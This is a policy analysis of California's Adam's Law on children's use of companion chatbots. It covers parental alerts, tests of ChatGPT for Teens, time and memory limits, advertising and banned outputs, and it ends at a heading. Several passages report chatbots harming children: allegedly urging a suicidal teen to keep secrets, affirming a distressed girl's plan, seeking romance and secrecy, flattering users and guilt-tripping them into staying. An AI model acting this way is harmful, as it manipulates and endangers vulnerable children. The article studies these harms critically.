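Suppose an operator has 1,000,000 teenage users and 0.15% of them, or 1,500, are at risk in a given week. Its detector catches 90% of those at risk and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else. The detector then finds 1,350 at-risk teenagers and misses 150. It also wrongly flags about 4,990 others, so nearly four in five of the teenagers it flags are not at risk.

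The result depends heavily on how rare the danger is and how often the detector errs. The table changes one of these at a time and keeps the catch rate at 90%. In the middle row, only one in ten of the teenagers at risk meets the law's standard of imminent danger.

| Assumption | In danger | Found | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% at risk, 0.5% false alarms | 1,500 | 1,350 | 150 | 4,990 | 21% |
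| 0.015% in imminent danger, 0.5% false alarms | 150 | 135 | 15 | 5,000 | 3% |
| 0.15% at risk, 0.05% false alarms | 1,500 | 1,350 | 150 | 500 | 73% |

Reviewers can remove many of the false alarms. In the first case, they would read about 6,340 conversations. If they dismissed nine in ten of the false alarms and one in 20 of the real cases, about 1,280 real cases and 500 false alarms would be left, so 72% of the remaining alerts would be correct. The number of teenagers missed would rise from 150 to about 220. At ten minutes per conversation, the work would occupy about 26 full-time reviewers each week for every million teenagers.

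Showing a crisis line to 4,990 teenagers who do not need it is a small nuisance, but wrongly telling their families that they may be suicidal is much worse. Parents who receive two or three false alerts may also stop reading them. An operator can therefore sensibly use a low cut-off for showing the crisis line and a much higher one, with human review, for alerting parents. A law that required both responses could have allowed for different cut-offs.

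The number of linked accounts matters at least as much as the detector. If a fifth of the teenagers had a linked parent, and linking was equally common among those at risk, alerts could reach the parents of only 270 of the 1,350. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute warned in *What We Still Need to Know About the New ChatGPT for Teens* that parental controls don't help most families, because people don't understand or adopt them. Adam's Law may raise the number of linked accounts somewhat, since only a linked parent can relax a child's default time limits, and a teenager who wants more time will have to ask a parent.

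The monitoring software that some schools run on pupils' accounts has the same problem with rare events, but its alerts usually go to someone better placed to check them. A counsellor can speak to the pupil the same day and may already know that the class is reading *Romeo and Juliet*. The school also knows who the pupil is and whom to call, so it does not depend on a parent having linked an account. A chatbot operator lacks these advantages. However, a school sees only what pupils write on its own accounts or devices, and a teenager is more likely to confide in a chatbot on a personal phone at night.

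### Testing ChatGPT's alerts and referrals

The most detailed recent test is the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Its testers sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts, about half before OpenAI launched its teenage version on 18 August 2026 and half after. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource.

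After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the referrals that the psychiatrists thought necessary. It also fell short of the institute's 95% threshold on three of five severe harms. The miss rate can't be compared directly with OpenAI's much lower 9%, because the institute's prompts covered many conditions besides suicide, including eating disorders, for which Adam's Law may not require a referral. The result is therefore a warning about ChatGPT's judgement in general, but it can't be used to estimate how often ChatGPT would break the law.

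In a separate experiment, the institute tested parental alerts and found that no parent account received one. Testers created more than a dozen new accounts with teenage ages and linked each to a parent's account before starting to chat. They played four invented teenagers, each with a crisis involving suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder, and disclosed the crisis explicitly from the first few exchanges. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour.

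Alerts did arrive on accounts that testers had used for weeks:

| Account | Prompts | Prompts that warranted a crisis resource | Alerts | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch, age 13 | 990 | 541 | 2 | Three hours and three days after the first crisis-level disclosure |
| After launch, age 13 | 450 | 251 | 2 | Within an hour of testing on the subject |

Headlines focused on the fact that 450 prompts produced two alerts. That ratio is not a failure rate, because nobody would want a separate alert for every message, and a parent who has received one about suicide already knows the most important thing. The institute's better criticism is that the alerts did not recur as the conversations continued and did not include the time of the conversation that triggered them. A parent who reads one on Friday cannot tell whether it refers to that morning or the day before.

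The institute concluded that alerts depend much more on a history of sensitive conversations than on how serious a single disclosure is. If so, the feature would miss a teenager who had used ChatGPT only for homework before disclosing a suicide plan.

OpenAI disputes the test. It told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, and has since added this to a help page. A spokesperson said most of the tests may have begun and ended before the controls were active, according to a Reuters report carried by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026). OpenAI told Tech Times UK that it uses the time to check the adult's identity, because connecting a teenager to the wrong parent, or to someone malicious, would be dangerous. The institute replied that some of its accounts had been linked for more than three hours and still produced no alerts.

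OpenAI's explanation weakens the institute's conclusion more than the institute acknowledges. The accounts that produced alerts had weeks of sensitive conversations, but they had also been in use long enough for any activation delay to pass. Either fact could explain why those accounts produced alerts and the new ones did not. Only results from new accounts linked for more than three hours can show which explanation is right, so the case against OpenAI depends on how many of those accounts there were. Testers could easily settle the question by repeating the test and waiting a day after linking the accounts.

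Even by OpenAI's description, a mother who linked her account one evening because she was worried would have had no protection for the first few hours. The help page did not yet mention this delay.

Common Sense Media supported SB 1119, so it is not a neutral party. The Youth AI Safety Institute gets its funding from philanthropists and companies, including some whose products it tests, according to its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026). The test also has technical limits, because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds and the institute did not measure how often its scorers agreed. The results of the new-account experiment, though, are simple enough that scorers could hardly have disagreed about them.

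The institute compares ChatGPT with mental health apps made for teenagers. When its testers disclosed the same kind of content on those apps, the companies phoned a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. This is a demanding standard for ChatGPT, because specialist apps have far fewer users and are designed for such disclosures, but it shows that a fast warning is technically possible.

Other chatbots have had similar results. In November 2025 Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, using teenage accounts where it could, and found that they missed warning signs of conditions such as depression, eating disorders and psychosis. According to Education Week (2025), Meta said the test predated important updates, and a second company said the test ignored safeguards that included parental notifications. Companies change their products quickly, so the objection that a test is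 out of date is often fair. But outsiders are then nearly always criticising an older version, which is a good reason to make operators test continuously themselves.

### Whether alerts silence children or expose them

Adam's Law requires operators to tell children with linked accounts, in clear language, that a parent may be notified, and to tell them again when this happens. These warnings give teenagers a reason to say less, and some will open a second account or keep quiet. The alert system makes those teenagers less safe if they would otherwise have told the chatbot about their suicidal thoughts and received a good referral.

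Keeping the alerts secret would be worse than disclosing them. The first teenager to discover a secret alert would tell her friends, and they would all have reason to distrust the chatbot's other assurances. Therapists face the same difficulty and explain at the start when they would have to involve a parent, and many young clients still talk to them. ChatGPT does not yet seem to do this. Tech Times UK reported that, according to Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, it tells teenagers that it will not tell anybody about their conversations. After July 2027, giving that assurance to a child with a linked account would contradict the disclosure the law requires.

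Not every child who confides in a chatbot wants secrecy. The Raines allege that Adam wrote of wanting someone in his family to find out, and an alert would have told them. Operators could use their own data to learn how many teenagers are like him and how many would stop confiding, by comparing how often teenagers disclose suicidal thoughts before and after their accounts are linked to a parent's. The comparison would need care, since parents may link accounts because they are already worried.

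The danger at home is more specific, and the exception for it is well drafted. A risk that a parent would hurt the child is enough to rule out the notice, even if the operator isn't sure. But a reviewer who sees one flagged exchange may miss a message from three weeks earlier about a violent father, or about a secret that would get the child thrown out of the house. The law restricts memory by default but lets an operator keep information needed for a child's safety, so the operator could show the reviewer earlier warnings of this kind.

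Deciding whether to alert a parent can be hard. One of the institute's invented teenagers was a 14-year-old whose mother had died and who lived with an abusive father, the person most likely to receive the alert. The institute counted the lack of an alert as a failure, as it did for the other teenagers. Under Adam's Law, sending no alert might have been right, provided that ChatGPT connected her to a crisis line. A test that counts only alerts can't show whether a system detected the danger or missed it.

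The alerts ChatGPT sent named a general subject, such as suicide or disordered eating, and did not reproduce the conversation. That protects a teenager who mentioned a boyfriend or a religious doubt in the same chat. Adding the time of the conversation, as the institute wants, would help parents act without revealing anything else. Parents may learn more later, because section 21812.5 preserves any right they already have under California privacy law to request a child's personal information. A parent could then obtain chats that an operator keeps for three years as evidence, including those the child wrote about that parent.

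## Limits on time, memory, notifications and advertising

Adam's Law limits children's ordinary use of companion chatbots starting on 1 July 2027. Under the enacted text published by CalMatters, an operator must by default end a child's session after one hour and cap the child's total use of all its companion chatbots at two hours a day. It must also switch off push notifications and persistent conversational memory.

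Only a parent can change these default settings, and only from an account linked to the child's. An emancipated 17-year-old, who is legally independent of her parents, must therefore keep the defaults until she turns 18. This seems to be an oversight in the law, which does not count anyone as her parent.

The final law is stricter about notifications than the late-June version, which barred them only during set hours, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. It is looser about memory because it drops the 48-hour deletion rule and only restricts how a chatbot uses old conversations.

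### One evening at 15 and at 17

For example, a 15-year-old whose parents have not linked an account spends 20 minutes at lunch talking to a character on one of a company's apps. At 7:00 p.m. she opens the company's main chatbot for help with chemistry, and at 8:00 it has to stop. When she returns at 8:30 to talk about an argument with a friend, the chatbot does not draw on the chemistry session or on what she wrote about the same friend last week. At 9:10 she runs out of time for the day, and the chatbot cannot send a notification later to ask how things went.

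A 17-year-old in the same position gets the same hours and no notifications, but the rule on memory is different. He can reopen Tuesday's conversation about a college essay and continue it. From the age of 16, the law does not count this as persistent memory, as long as the operator doesn't use the stored conversations to build a lasting profile of him.

The operator can also switch full memory on for him by default if it has "effective guardrails" to keep memory from weakening its safety measures. For example, the operator could stop the chatbot from using memory to revive subjects it has identified as risky for children. The chatbot might then remember which colleges he likes but should not return to what he wrote in March about hurting himself.

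It is less clear whether the 15-year-old could reopen Tuesday's conversation. An operator could argue that continuing a conversation differs from using it in a new one. But the drafters wrote an exception for children of 16 and over, which suggests they thought the general rule would otherwise forbid continuing a conversation. A cautious operator would let her read the old conversation but make her start a new one.

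Parents who link their account to their child's could allow four hours of chatbot use a day during exams, for example. The law guarantees the option to block the chatbot altogether only to parents of children under 16.

### Gaps in the time limits

The law does not define a "continuous usage session" or set a minimum break between sessions. A child who reaches the one-hour limit might be able to start again a few minutes later. The daily cap is therefore likely to matter more than the session limit.

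The daily cap applies separately to each operator's chatbots, so a teenager who uses three companies' products could spend six hours a day with them. The cap also doesn't restrict use at night. If an operator counts days from midnight, a child could use one day's two hours before midnight and the next day's two hours right after, with a short break each hour. By his family's figures, the cap would have nearly halved the time Adam Raine was spending on ChatGPT by March 2025, but it would not have kept him off it at night.

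The law also makes no exception for a child in crisis. If a girl discloses a suicide plan in the fifty-ninth minute, the operator must still end the session a minute later. The operator would need to put the connection to a crisis line on the screen she sees when time is up, and the law should have required this.

### Whether memory is a danger or a safeguard

A chatbot's memory can deepen a user's attachment, as the Raines say ChatGPT's did with Adam, and it can also serve as a safeguard, as OpenAI argues.

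Chatbots commonly store memories as short notes, such as "the user is vegetarian", and add them to the text the model reads at the start of each new conversation. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how such notes affect 18 models. It paired sets of memories with questions that deserved a neutral answer, and counted how often the model slanted its answer towards the user's stored beliefs or identity. The median model did so in 97% of these cases.

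That figure greatly overstates how often it would happen in ordinary use, because the researchers had a program search for pairs of memories and questions that made models fail, then kept the most effective ones. The test is good evidence that memory can produce sycophancy across many models, but it doesn't measure how often teenagers would encounter it.

Memory can also carry a correction into later conversations. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared stored conversations in which the assistant had supported a user's mistake with others in which it had criticised it. With the memory system Zep, the later rate of sycophancy on moral questions was 24.8% after support and 15.7% after criticism. The effect of memory on a child therefore depends partly on how well the chatbot handled earlier conversations, and a chatbot that handled them badly will tend to repeat the harm.

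*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the best test of the attachment claim. In the study, 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and the researchers randomly decided whether it could draw on each person's earlier chats. Participants clearly noticed the difference, but memory did not make the chatbot more engaging or likeable and had no measurable effect on emotional or social health. Memory did move people's view of the chatbot about three points towards "friend" on a scale from tool to friend.

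The same trial randomly varied how hard the chatbot tried to form a relationship, through humour, simulated emotion and signs of personal interest. People rated chatbots that sought a relationship more than 14 points closer to "friend" than those that avoided one, and felt sadder when conversations with them ended. They also thought the warmer versions knew them better, even when those versions had no memory. A chatbot's manner seems to create much more attachment than its memory does, at least in adults who use it briefly. The trial cannot rule out a larger effect of memory on a lonely 16-year-old who talks to a chatbot for hours.

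The law largely resolves the dispute by separating memory used for safety from memory used for personalisation. Its definition of persistent memory excludes information "necessary to ensure the child's safety", so an operator can remember that a 15-year-old mentioned suicide on Monday and answer an ambiguous question more carefully on Tuesday. OpenAI already keeps safety summaries, which it describes as separate from general personalisation and long-term memory. This undercuts the company's argument, because a chatbot that can keep a short note about danger does not need to remember a child's tastes and friendships to keep the child safe.

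OpenAI's case for memory in teaching is stronger, since a tutor is less effective if it has no record of which algebra a pupil has mastered. The definition also excludes information needed to enable "user preferences, including, but not limited to, educational settings". This exclusion might cover a pupil's preferred style of explanation, but probably not a record of what she got wrong last week.

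### What studies of heavy use can show

The trial most often cited in support of limits comes from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. At the end, those who had spent more time with it were lonelier, socialized less and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, after adjustment for their starting scores.

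But the researchers randomly assigned only whether people typed or used one of two voices, and whether they discussed personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. The companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), lists the team's preregistered research questions, which concern voice and topic. The researchers did not assign how much time people spent, so the link with time is only a correlation. People who grew lonelier during the month may have talked to ChatGPT more as a result.

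The differences between the assigned groups were small and mixed. People given personal topics finished slightly lonelier than those who chose freely, but less dependent on the chatbot. Voice users finished slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. These comparisons are less reliable than they look, because the researchers adjusted for how long people talked, which the assignment itself had changed.

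The trial also provides little evidence about the law's specific limits. Participants had a mean age of about 40 and averaged just over five minutes a day. The heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes, less than a quarter of the two hours that Adam's Law allows.

The trial had no group that stayed away from chatbots, so it can't show whether using one is better or worse than using none. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a smaller trial, lasting 21 days, that randomly assigned 183 people to chat daily with an AI companion or play word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

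Longer studies follow people who chose their own level of use. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, 439 of whom answered a second survey about a year later. People who stayed heavily involved with their chatbots reported lower well-being, mostly because they spent less time with others in person. The associations were small. The second survey measured chatbot use and time with other people at the same time, so some users may have lost touch with friends first and then turned to the chatbot.

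Why people use a chatbot may matter more than how often. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) followed 114 adults for a year. Problematic use correlated more strongly with using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties (0.69) than with frequency of use (0.44). Part of the difference arises because the scale for problematic use itself includes turning to the chatbot to relieve helplessness or anxiety. Still, the result raises doubts about a time limit, which treats an hour spent on chemistry the same as an hour spent confiding. The one-hour session limit also has little direct support. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a survey of people who used companion chatbots, found no significant direct link between session length and loneliness.

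Very little of this research concerns children, although *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 28% of American teenagers used a chatbot daily. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, a one-time survey of 20,847 American adults, found that daily users of generative AI had 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, describes a study that followed Chinese adolescents over time. In that study, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. The review calls long-term evidence on adolescents especially limited.

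If the Chinese result holds elsewhere, many of the heaviest young users were already struggling. A time limit would then do little about the cause of their distress, though it might still protect their sleep and their time with other people. None of these studies gives a reason to choose two hours over one or three. The number is a guess, which is easier to accept in a default that a parent can change than in a fixed ban.

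### Compulsory limits on gaming

South Korea and China have both tried compulsory limits on children's gaming. From 2011 until the start of 2022, South Korea barred children under 16 from online computer games between midnight and six in the morning. *Effect of the Online Game Shutdown Policy on Internet Use, Internet Addiction, and Sleeping Hours in Korean Adolescents* (Choi et al., 2018) found that teenagers' internet use fell in the year after the rule began and then rose again, and concluded that the long-term effect was practically insignificant. The rule did not cover phone games, and much of the playing moved to phones.

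China's rule was closer to California's. From November 2019, it limited under-18s to 90 minutes of online games on most days. Zendle and colleagues analysed about seven billion hours of play from one segment of the industry and found no evidence that the limit reduced heavy gaming (*No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*, 2023). Their data did not identify players' ages, so adults' play could have masked a fall among children. In 2021, after the period they studied, China tightened the limit to about three hours a week.

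These results are discouraging for California, because a child can move from one chatbot to another as easily as from a computer game to a phone game. One advantage of Adam's Law is that a teenager who wants more time can ask a parent, and so has less reason to get around the limit.

### How many parents use the controls

That advantage depends on parents linking their accounts, and few have done so elsewhere. In January 2024 Evan Spiegel, who runs the company behind Snapchat, told US senators that about 400,000 teenagers had linked their accounts to a parent's. That was about 2% of Snapchat's roughly 20 million teenage users in the country. A study by the Family Online Safety Institute, a non-profit, found that parents also largely under-used the controls on their children's devices (Fortune, 2025).

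Uptake should be higher under Adam's Law, because teenagers who want more time need a linked parent and operators must promote the controls with reminders and tutorials. But even at ten times Snapchat's rate, four in five children would still have the law's default settings.

### ChatGPT for Teens beside the law's defaults

OpenAI released ChatGPT for Teens, its version for 13- to 17-year-olds, ten months before the limits take effect. The product focuses on schoolwork, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Study Mode uses questions to guide students through a problem, and teenagers who seem to want an assignment done for them can get a reminder directing them to it. Families can also set Study Hours, during which Study Mode is on by default.

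Parents with linked accounts can set Quiet Hours, when the teenager can't use ChatGPT. They can also manage voice, image generation, saved memories and the use of conversations to improve OpenAI's models, but they can't read the chats, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026). Changes may not take effect immediately, and some apply only to new conversations.

| Setting | Adam's Law, from July 2027 | ChatGPT for Teens, August 2026 |
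|---|---|---|
| One session | One hour | Break reminders, with no announced cap |
| One day | Two hours across the operator's chatbots | No announced cap; a linked parent can set Quiet Hours |
| Memory, under 16 | Off | Available; a linked parent can switch it off |
| Memory, 16 and 17 | Off unless the operator has effective guardrails | Available; a linked parent can switch it off |
| No linked parent | The limits stay in place | No Quiet Hours set by a parent |

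The law restricts time and memory by default and lets parents relax the limits, whereas OpenAI's version requires parents to set them. Because so few parents link accounts, this difference matters more than any feature in the table. A 15-year-old with no linked parent can now use ChatGPT all evening with only reminders to stop, but will be limited to two hours from July 2027.

The law also changes what a teenager gains by disconnecting from a parent's account. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* explains that a parent can connect to a teenager's account only if the teenager accepts. The teenager can later disconnect, and Neowin's *OpenAI launches parental controls for ChatGPT to protect teens* notes that the parent is then notified. Today, disconnecting frees the teenager from the parent's restrictions, but under Adam's Law, a teenager whose mother had allowed four hours would go back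 to two.

OpenAI will have to add the time limits and, for younger teenagers, reverse its approach to memory. It will also have to treat 15-year-olds and 16-year-olds differently. The age signal from a phone already separates them, but an estimate that someone is under 18 does not.

### Advertising, data and interface design

Adam's Law forbids operators from showing children advertising based on the children's activity across other companies' sites and apps. Operators may not use personal information from a child's chats to target advertising at that child. They may show labelled, age-appropriate advertisements based on the child's age, approximate location and device, and on any interest in goods or services the child expresses during the session. They may not use these details to build a profile.

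A girl who asks which running shoes suit flat feet could therefore see a shoe advertisement, but the operator could not use her question to target her with one the next week. If she writes that she hates her body, an advertisement for a diet product would break the rule, since she has expressed no interest in buying anything. The rule is harder to apply to a boy who writes that he can't sleep and wishes something would help, because an advertiser would see interest in sleep remedies where a parent would see a child confiding a problem.

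The law is weaker on this point than the ballot measure that OpenAI shared with Common Sense Media. OpenAI had already accepted that measure's complete ban, which would have avoided this problem.

The rules on data are stricter. An operator may not sell personal information it gathers from a child through the chatbot. It may use or share the information only as necessary to provide or maintain a service the child requested, to protect safety and security, or to comply with the law and defend legal claims. The provision on legal claims would let a company use a child's chats to defend itself if the family sued.

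These limits may also stop operators from training new models on children's conversations. Neowin reports that a linked parent can opt out of model training on ChatGPT, so OpenAI can use a teenager's conversations unless someone objects. Under Adam's Law, OpenAI would have to show that training was necessary to provide or maintain the service the child had asked for. Fixing a safety filter could plausibly meet that test, but building a new model is much less likely to. The section does not let a parent waive the limit.

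The law also bans dark patterns in the features and controls it requires. Dark patterns are design choices that substantially impair a user's ability to decide freely. An operator could not hide the time settings five menus deep, or make "allow unlimited use" a bright button and "keep the limit" a faint grey link. The ban does not cover design choices elsewhere in the product, such as a chatbot ending every answer with a question to keep the child typing. By 1 January 2028, and every two years after that, operators must also test whether representative groups of children and parents can find and use the safety features.

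## What a chatbot may not say to a child

The ban on dark patterns covers menus and buttons, but Maria Raine's complaint was mostly about the conversation itself, which section 21812(d)(5) of Adam's Law addresses. From 1 July 2027, an operator that admits children must take "reasonable measures to prevent" its chatbot from producing 14 kinds of output, according to the enacted text published by CalMatters. These fall roughly into six groups.

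| Group | Outputs the operator must take reasonable measures to prevent |
|---|---|
| Danger | Encouraging the child to self-harm, think of suicide, use narcotics or alcohol, or eat in a disordered way; encouraging the child to cause others physical or severe emotional harm |
| Sex and romance | Engaging in obscene or sexual abuse material with the child; depicting the child or anyone else in it, including in deepfakes; expressing or simulating romantic interest |
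| False closeness | Claiming to be sentient, conscious, capable of emotion or human; claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship; excessive praise or flattery |
| Dependence | Encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support; discouraging breaks or suggesting that the child needs to return often; asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going; advertising that breaks the law's other rules |
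| Isolation | Discouraging the child from taking health or safety concerns to a professional or appropriate adult; encouraging or instructing the child to get around parental controls or hide use |
| Health care | Attempting to diagnose or treat the child |

The section adds that a chatbot may still give a child age-appropriate information or resources about abuse, neglect, bullying or other unsafe circumstances.

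### Gaps in the list

Some items closely match what the Raines allege. They say ChatGPT urged Adam to keep his suicidal thoughts between the two of them, which would be discouraging him from confiding in an appropriate adult. They also say it told Adam that his brother had met only the version of him that he let others see, which would come close to claiming a special understanding.

The list less clearly covers discussing suicide methods, which the Raines allege ChatGPT did with Adam. It prohibits "encouraging" self-harm, and a chatbot that neutrally answers a factual question and includes a crisis line has not obviously done that. SB 243's protocol against suicide and self-harm content fills most of this gap. The drafters could have closed it by writing "encouraging or instructing", as they did in the item on parental controls.

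The sexual items are narrow too. The list uses the California Penal Code's definition of "obscene matter," which covers only patently offensive material without serious value, so suggestive talk may not qualify. The list also doesn't replace SB 243's deleted duty to stop a chatbot from directly telling a known minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct. The item on romance should cover most such conversations, because the chatbot usually plays an admirer, but it would not cover a chatbot that played an older friend and gave bad advice about sex.

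The list also leaves out insults and other cruelty, though it names excessive praise. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies that parents had reported some chatbots telling children that they had no friends, or that guests had come to their birthday party only to mock them. The California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes the letter at length. An operator would have to deal with insults under its general duty to reduce foreseeable risks, which covers psychological harm only when it is severe.

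The rule on diagnosis and treatment may be too broad. A chatbot can explain what depression is but should not tell a girl that she has it, and the same applies to a rash or a sprained ankle. When a breathing exercise becomes treatment is much less clear. The rule exempts only chatbots that are designed to diagnose or treat and that federal regulators oversee as medical devices. A wellness app for teenagers that counts as a companion chatbot but lacks that status could not treat its users, even if its safeguards were better than ChatGPT's.

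### From a near ban to "reasonable measures"

SB 1119 began much closer to a flat ban. In the draft the Senate's privacy committee analysed in April, each response that broke the rules counted as a separate violation. Until August, the bill required "measures that prevent" the listed outputs, which a court could have read as meaning the measures had to work every time.

No developer could have met that guarantee. If an operator had a million child users who each received 20 replies a day, and one reply in 100,000 broke a rule, there would be 200 bad replies a day. At the April draft's maximum of $5,000 for a negligent violation, the operator would have faced penalties of up to $1 million a day, even though 99.999% of the chatbot's replies followed the rules. AB 1064 would have gone further by keeping children away from any chatbot foreseeably capable of certain harmful replies.

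The final wording holds the operator responsible for its precautions. One terrible reply is evidence that those precautions were poor, but does not prove it. A court would probably ask how serious the harm was, what the operator knew, and what better methods other companies were using at the time. That standard should rise as methods improve, unlike a fixed technical rule.

An operator can still fail the test. If a company learns from complaints that one of its characters begs children not to log off, and the character still does it three months later, a low overall rate of bad replies is a weak defence. A company that tests constantly and fixes the problems it finds would probably pass, even if one child received an awful reply. This treats the company fairly, though the child's family will not see it that way.

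The first of the two August rewrites gave examples of suitable measures: training the model, giving it standing instructions, changing its prompts in real time, or anything about as effective. The second deleted these examples. Operators no longer have to work from a list that could soon be out of date, but judges have lost a benchmark. The law requires operators to publish a high-level description of their measures, so outsiders will be able to compare what companies say they do.

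### How training rewards flattery

Sycophancy usually arises during training on human feedback, in which people choose the better of two answers to the same message. The developer trains a second program to predict these choices and score new answers, then adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that score higher.

The raters may prefer agreeable answers only slightly, choosing the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers 55 times in 100. But the scoring program learns to score agreeable answers higher, and training keeps pushing the chatbot toward them. The chatbot can end up agreeing with users far more than 55% of the time without anyone having asked for that.

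Supporters of the bill and the researchers whom legislators relied on described the cause of sycophancy differently. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy called it "a curated design choice". The Assembly privacy committee's staff quoted Batista and Griffiths (2026), who wrote in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that sycophantic models "inadvertently prioritize data that validates the user's narrative". Both descriptions can be right, because the tendency can begin by accident, but a company that keeps it after noticing that users come back for it has made a choice.

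The dispute mattered more under the April text. A reply was sycophantic only if it validated the user's preferences or desires for the primary purpose or effect of increasing engagement. It was "excessively" sycophantic only if it was also likely to substantially impair the user's autonomy. A prosecutor would probably have needed the company's internal records to prove that. Under the final law, the test is whether praise is "disproportionate to the context", which anyone can judge from the conversation.

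That change had a drawback, because sycophancy includes agreement as well as praise. If a boy says everyone at school hates him and a chatbot agrees, it has not flattered him, and it may not have done anything else on the list. Raine's complaint was about this kind of reply.

### How developers reduce it

Developers usually start with written rules for the model's behaviour. They prepare example answers that follow the rules, train the model on them, and then score its later answers against both the rules and raters' preferences. The attorneys general suggested starting earlier, by training the raters to recognise sycophantic answers. This is sensible because much of the trouble begins with the raters' preferences.

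After the Raines sued, OpenAI announced that age-appropriate behaviour rules would apply by default to teenagers' accounts, and that parents with linked accounts could control those rules. Such rules let a company use the same underlying model for teenagers and adults but have it answer them differently, provided the company knows which users are teenagers.

Standing instructions are text that the model reads before the user's first message. A developer can change them in an afternoon, but their effect may weaken over a long conversation. OpenAI has conceded that this happens to its safeguards in general. Software can partly solve the problem by inserting a reminder when it detects a risky subject.

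An output filter is a classifier or a simpler program that checks a reply before the child sees it. Snap blocks drug-related keywords in its chatbot, and xAI's Grok has a Kids Mode with filters for mature topics, according to the Assembly committee's staff. Filters work best when one reply is enough to reveal the problem, as with sexual content. They are much less useful against emotional reliance, because a kind reply such as "You can always talk to me" may do harm when a child reads it every night for weeks.

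### Evidence on sycophancy and false affection

The main experimental evidence before legislators came from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng et al., *Science*, 2026). The Assembly committee's staff wrote that AI answers validated users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people's answers did. This figure is relative, so if people had endorsed such behaviour in 20 cases out of 100, AI would have endorsed it in about 30.

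In one study, even a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict, and more convinced that they were right. Users also came to trust such chatbots more and wanted to use them again. For a child, the most likely harm is to friendships. If a girl asks a chatbot who was right in an argument with her best friend, it will often tell her that she was. Repeated answers like that could be especially harmful to a child with few friends. The study concerned conflicts between people, so it is much weaker evidence about how sycophantic chatbots affect users in despair.

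*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a chatbot's agreement could do more harm over time. In an "echo chamber of one", the chatbot reinforces a mistaken belief, the user states it more strongly, and the chatbot's next reply follows the stronger version. The theory fits what is known about how language models use earlier messages, but it only describes what could happen to vulnerable users and doesn't measure how many are affected.

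In a letter to the bills' authors, the Children's Advocacy Institute (2026) described two tests in which adults posed as teenagers to try out chatbot products. In one, reported by Stanford, a researcher posing as a teenage girl told an AI companion that she was hearing voices, and then that she was thinking of going into the middle of the woods. The companion replied that this sounded like an adventure. Few adults would accept that reply, but the law's list probably doesn't cover it, because the reply contains no flattery and encourages none of the dangers the law names.

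The other test, which Futurism published in 2024, used a Character.AI account presented as a 15-year-old's. A character complimented the user, said it would do everything it could to make her its girlfriend, and urged her to keep their conversations secret. Adam's Law covers both the romance and the secrecy. Testers and journalists tend to publish their worst results, so these examples show that the failures happen but not how often.

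The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy told legislators that 20% of students had been in a romantic relationship with an AI. That seems high, because if about half of teenagers use companion chatbots, as Minnesota's attorney general estimated, two in five of those users would have had a romance with one. But the case for the rule would still hold if the figure were much lower.

### Guilt, and New York's stricter list

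A chatbot can also keep a child talking by making her feel guilty about leaving. The attorneys general passed on reports of chatbots that claimed to be real people and told children they felt abandoned. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) summarises a memo in which the sponsor of a New York law described chatbots that simulate sadness when young users cast them aside, so that guilt keeps the users talking.

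Parents' reports and a sponsor's memo are weak evidence of how widespread this is. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, adults were sadder to leave chatbots that sought a relationship, which is stronger evidence that a chatbot's manner affects how people feel about leaving.

In California, a chatbot that tells a child it will be lonely without her does two things on the list, because it claims an emotion and discourages a break. If a chatbot promises to reveal a secret tomorrow, it claims no emotion, and a prosecutor would have to argue that the promise suggests she "needs to return frequently". A single promise might not be enough. A chatbot that ends every answer with a question only to keep her typing is probably not covered.

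New York's law goes further. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its 12 prohibited behaviours involving minors include "flattery or sycophancy", according to Popular AI (2026), in *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too*. Brinsa adds that the restrictions cover simulated emotions, personal opinions and the use of something a child confided the day before.

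Operators in New York must remove the restricted features or establish that the user is an adult. Some companies will probably build one children's version that meets both states' rules. If they do, children in California could notice a change in the chatbot's tone six months before Adam's Law requires one.

### A lonely child asks for comfort

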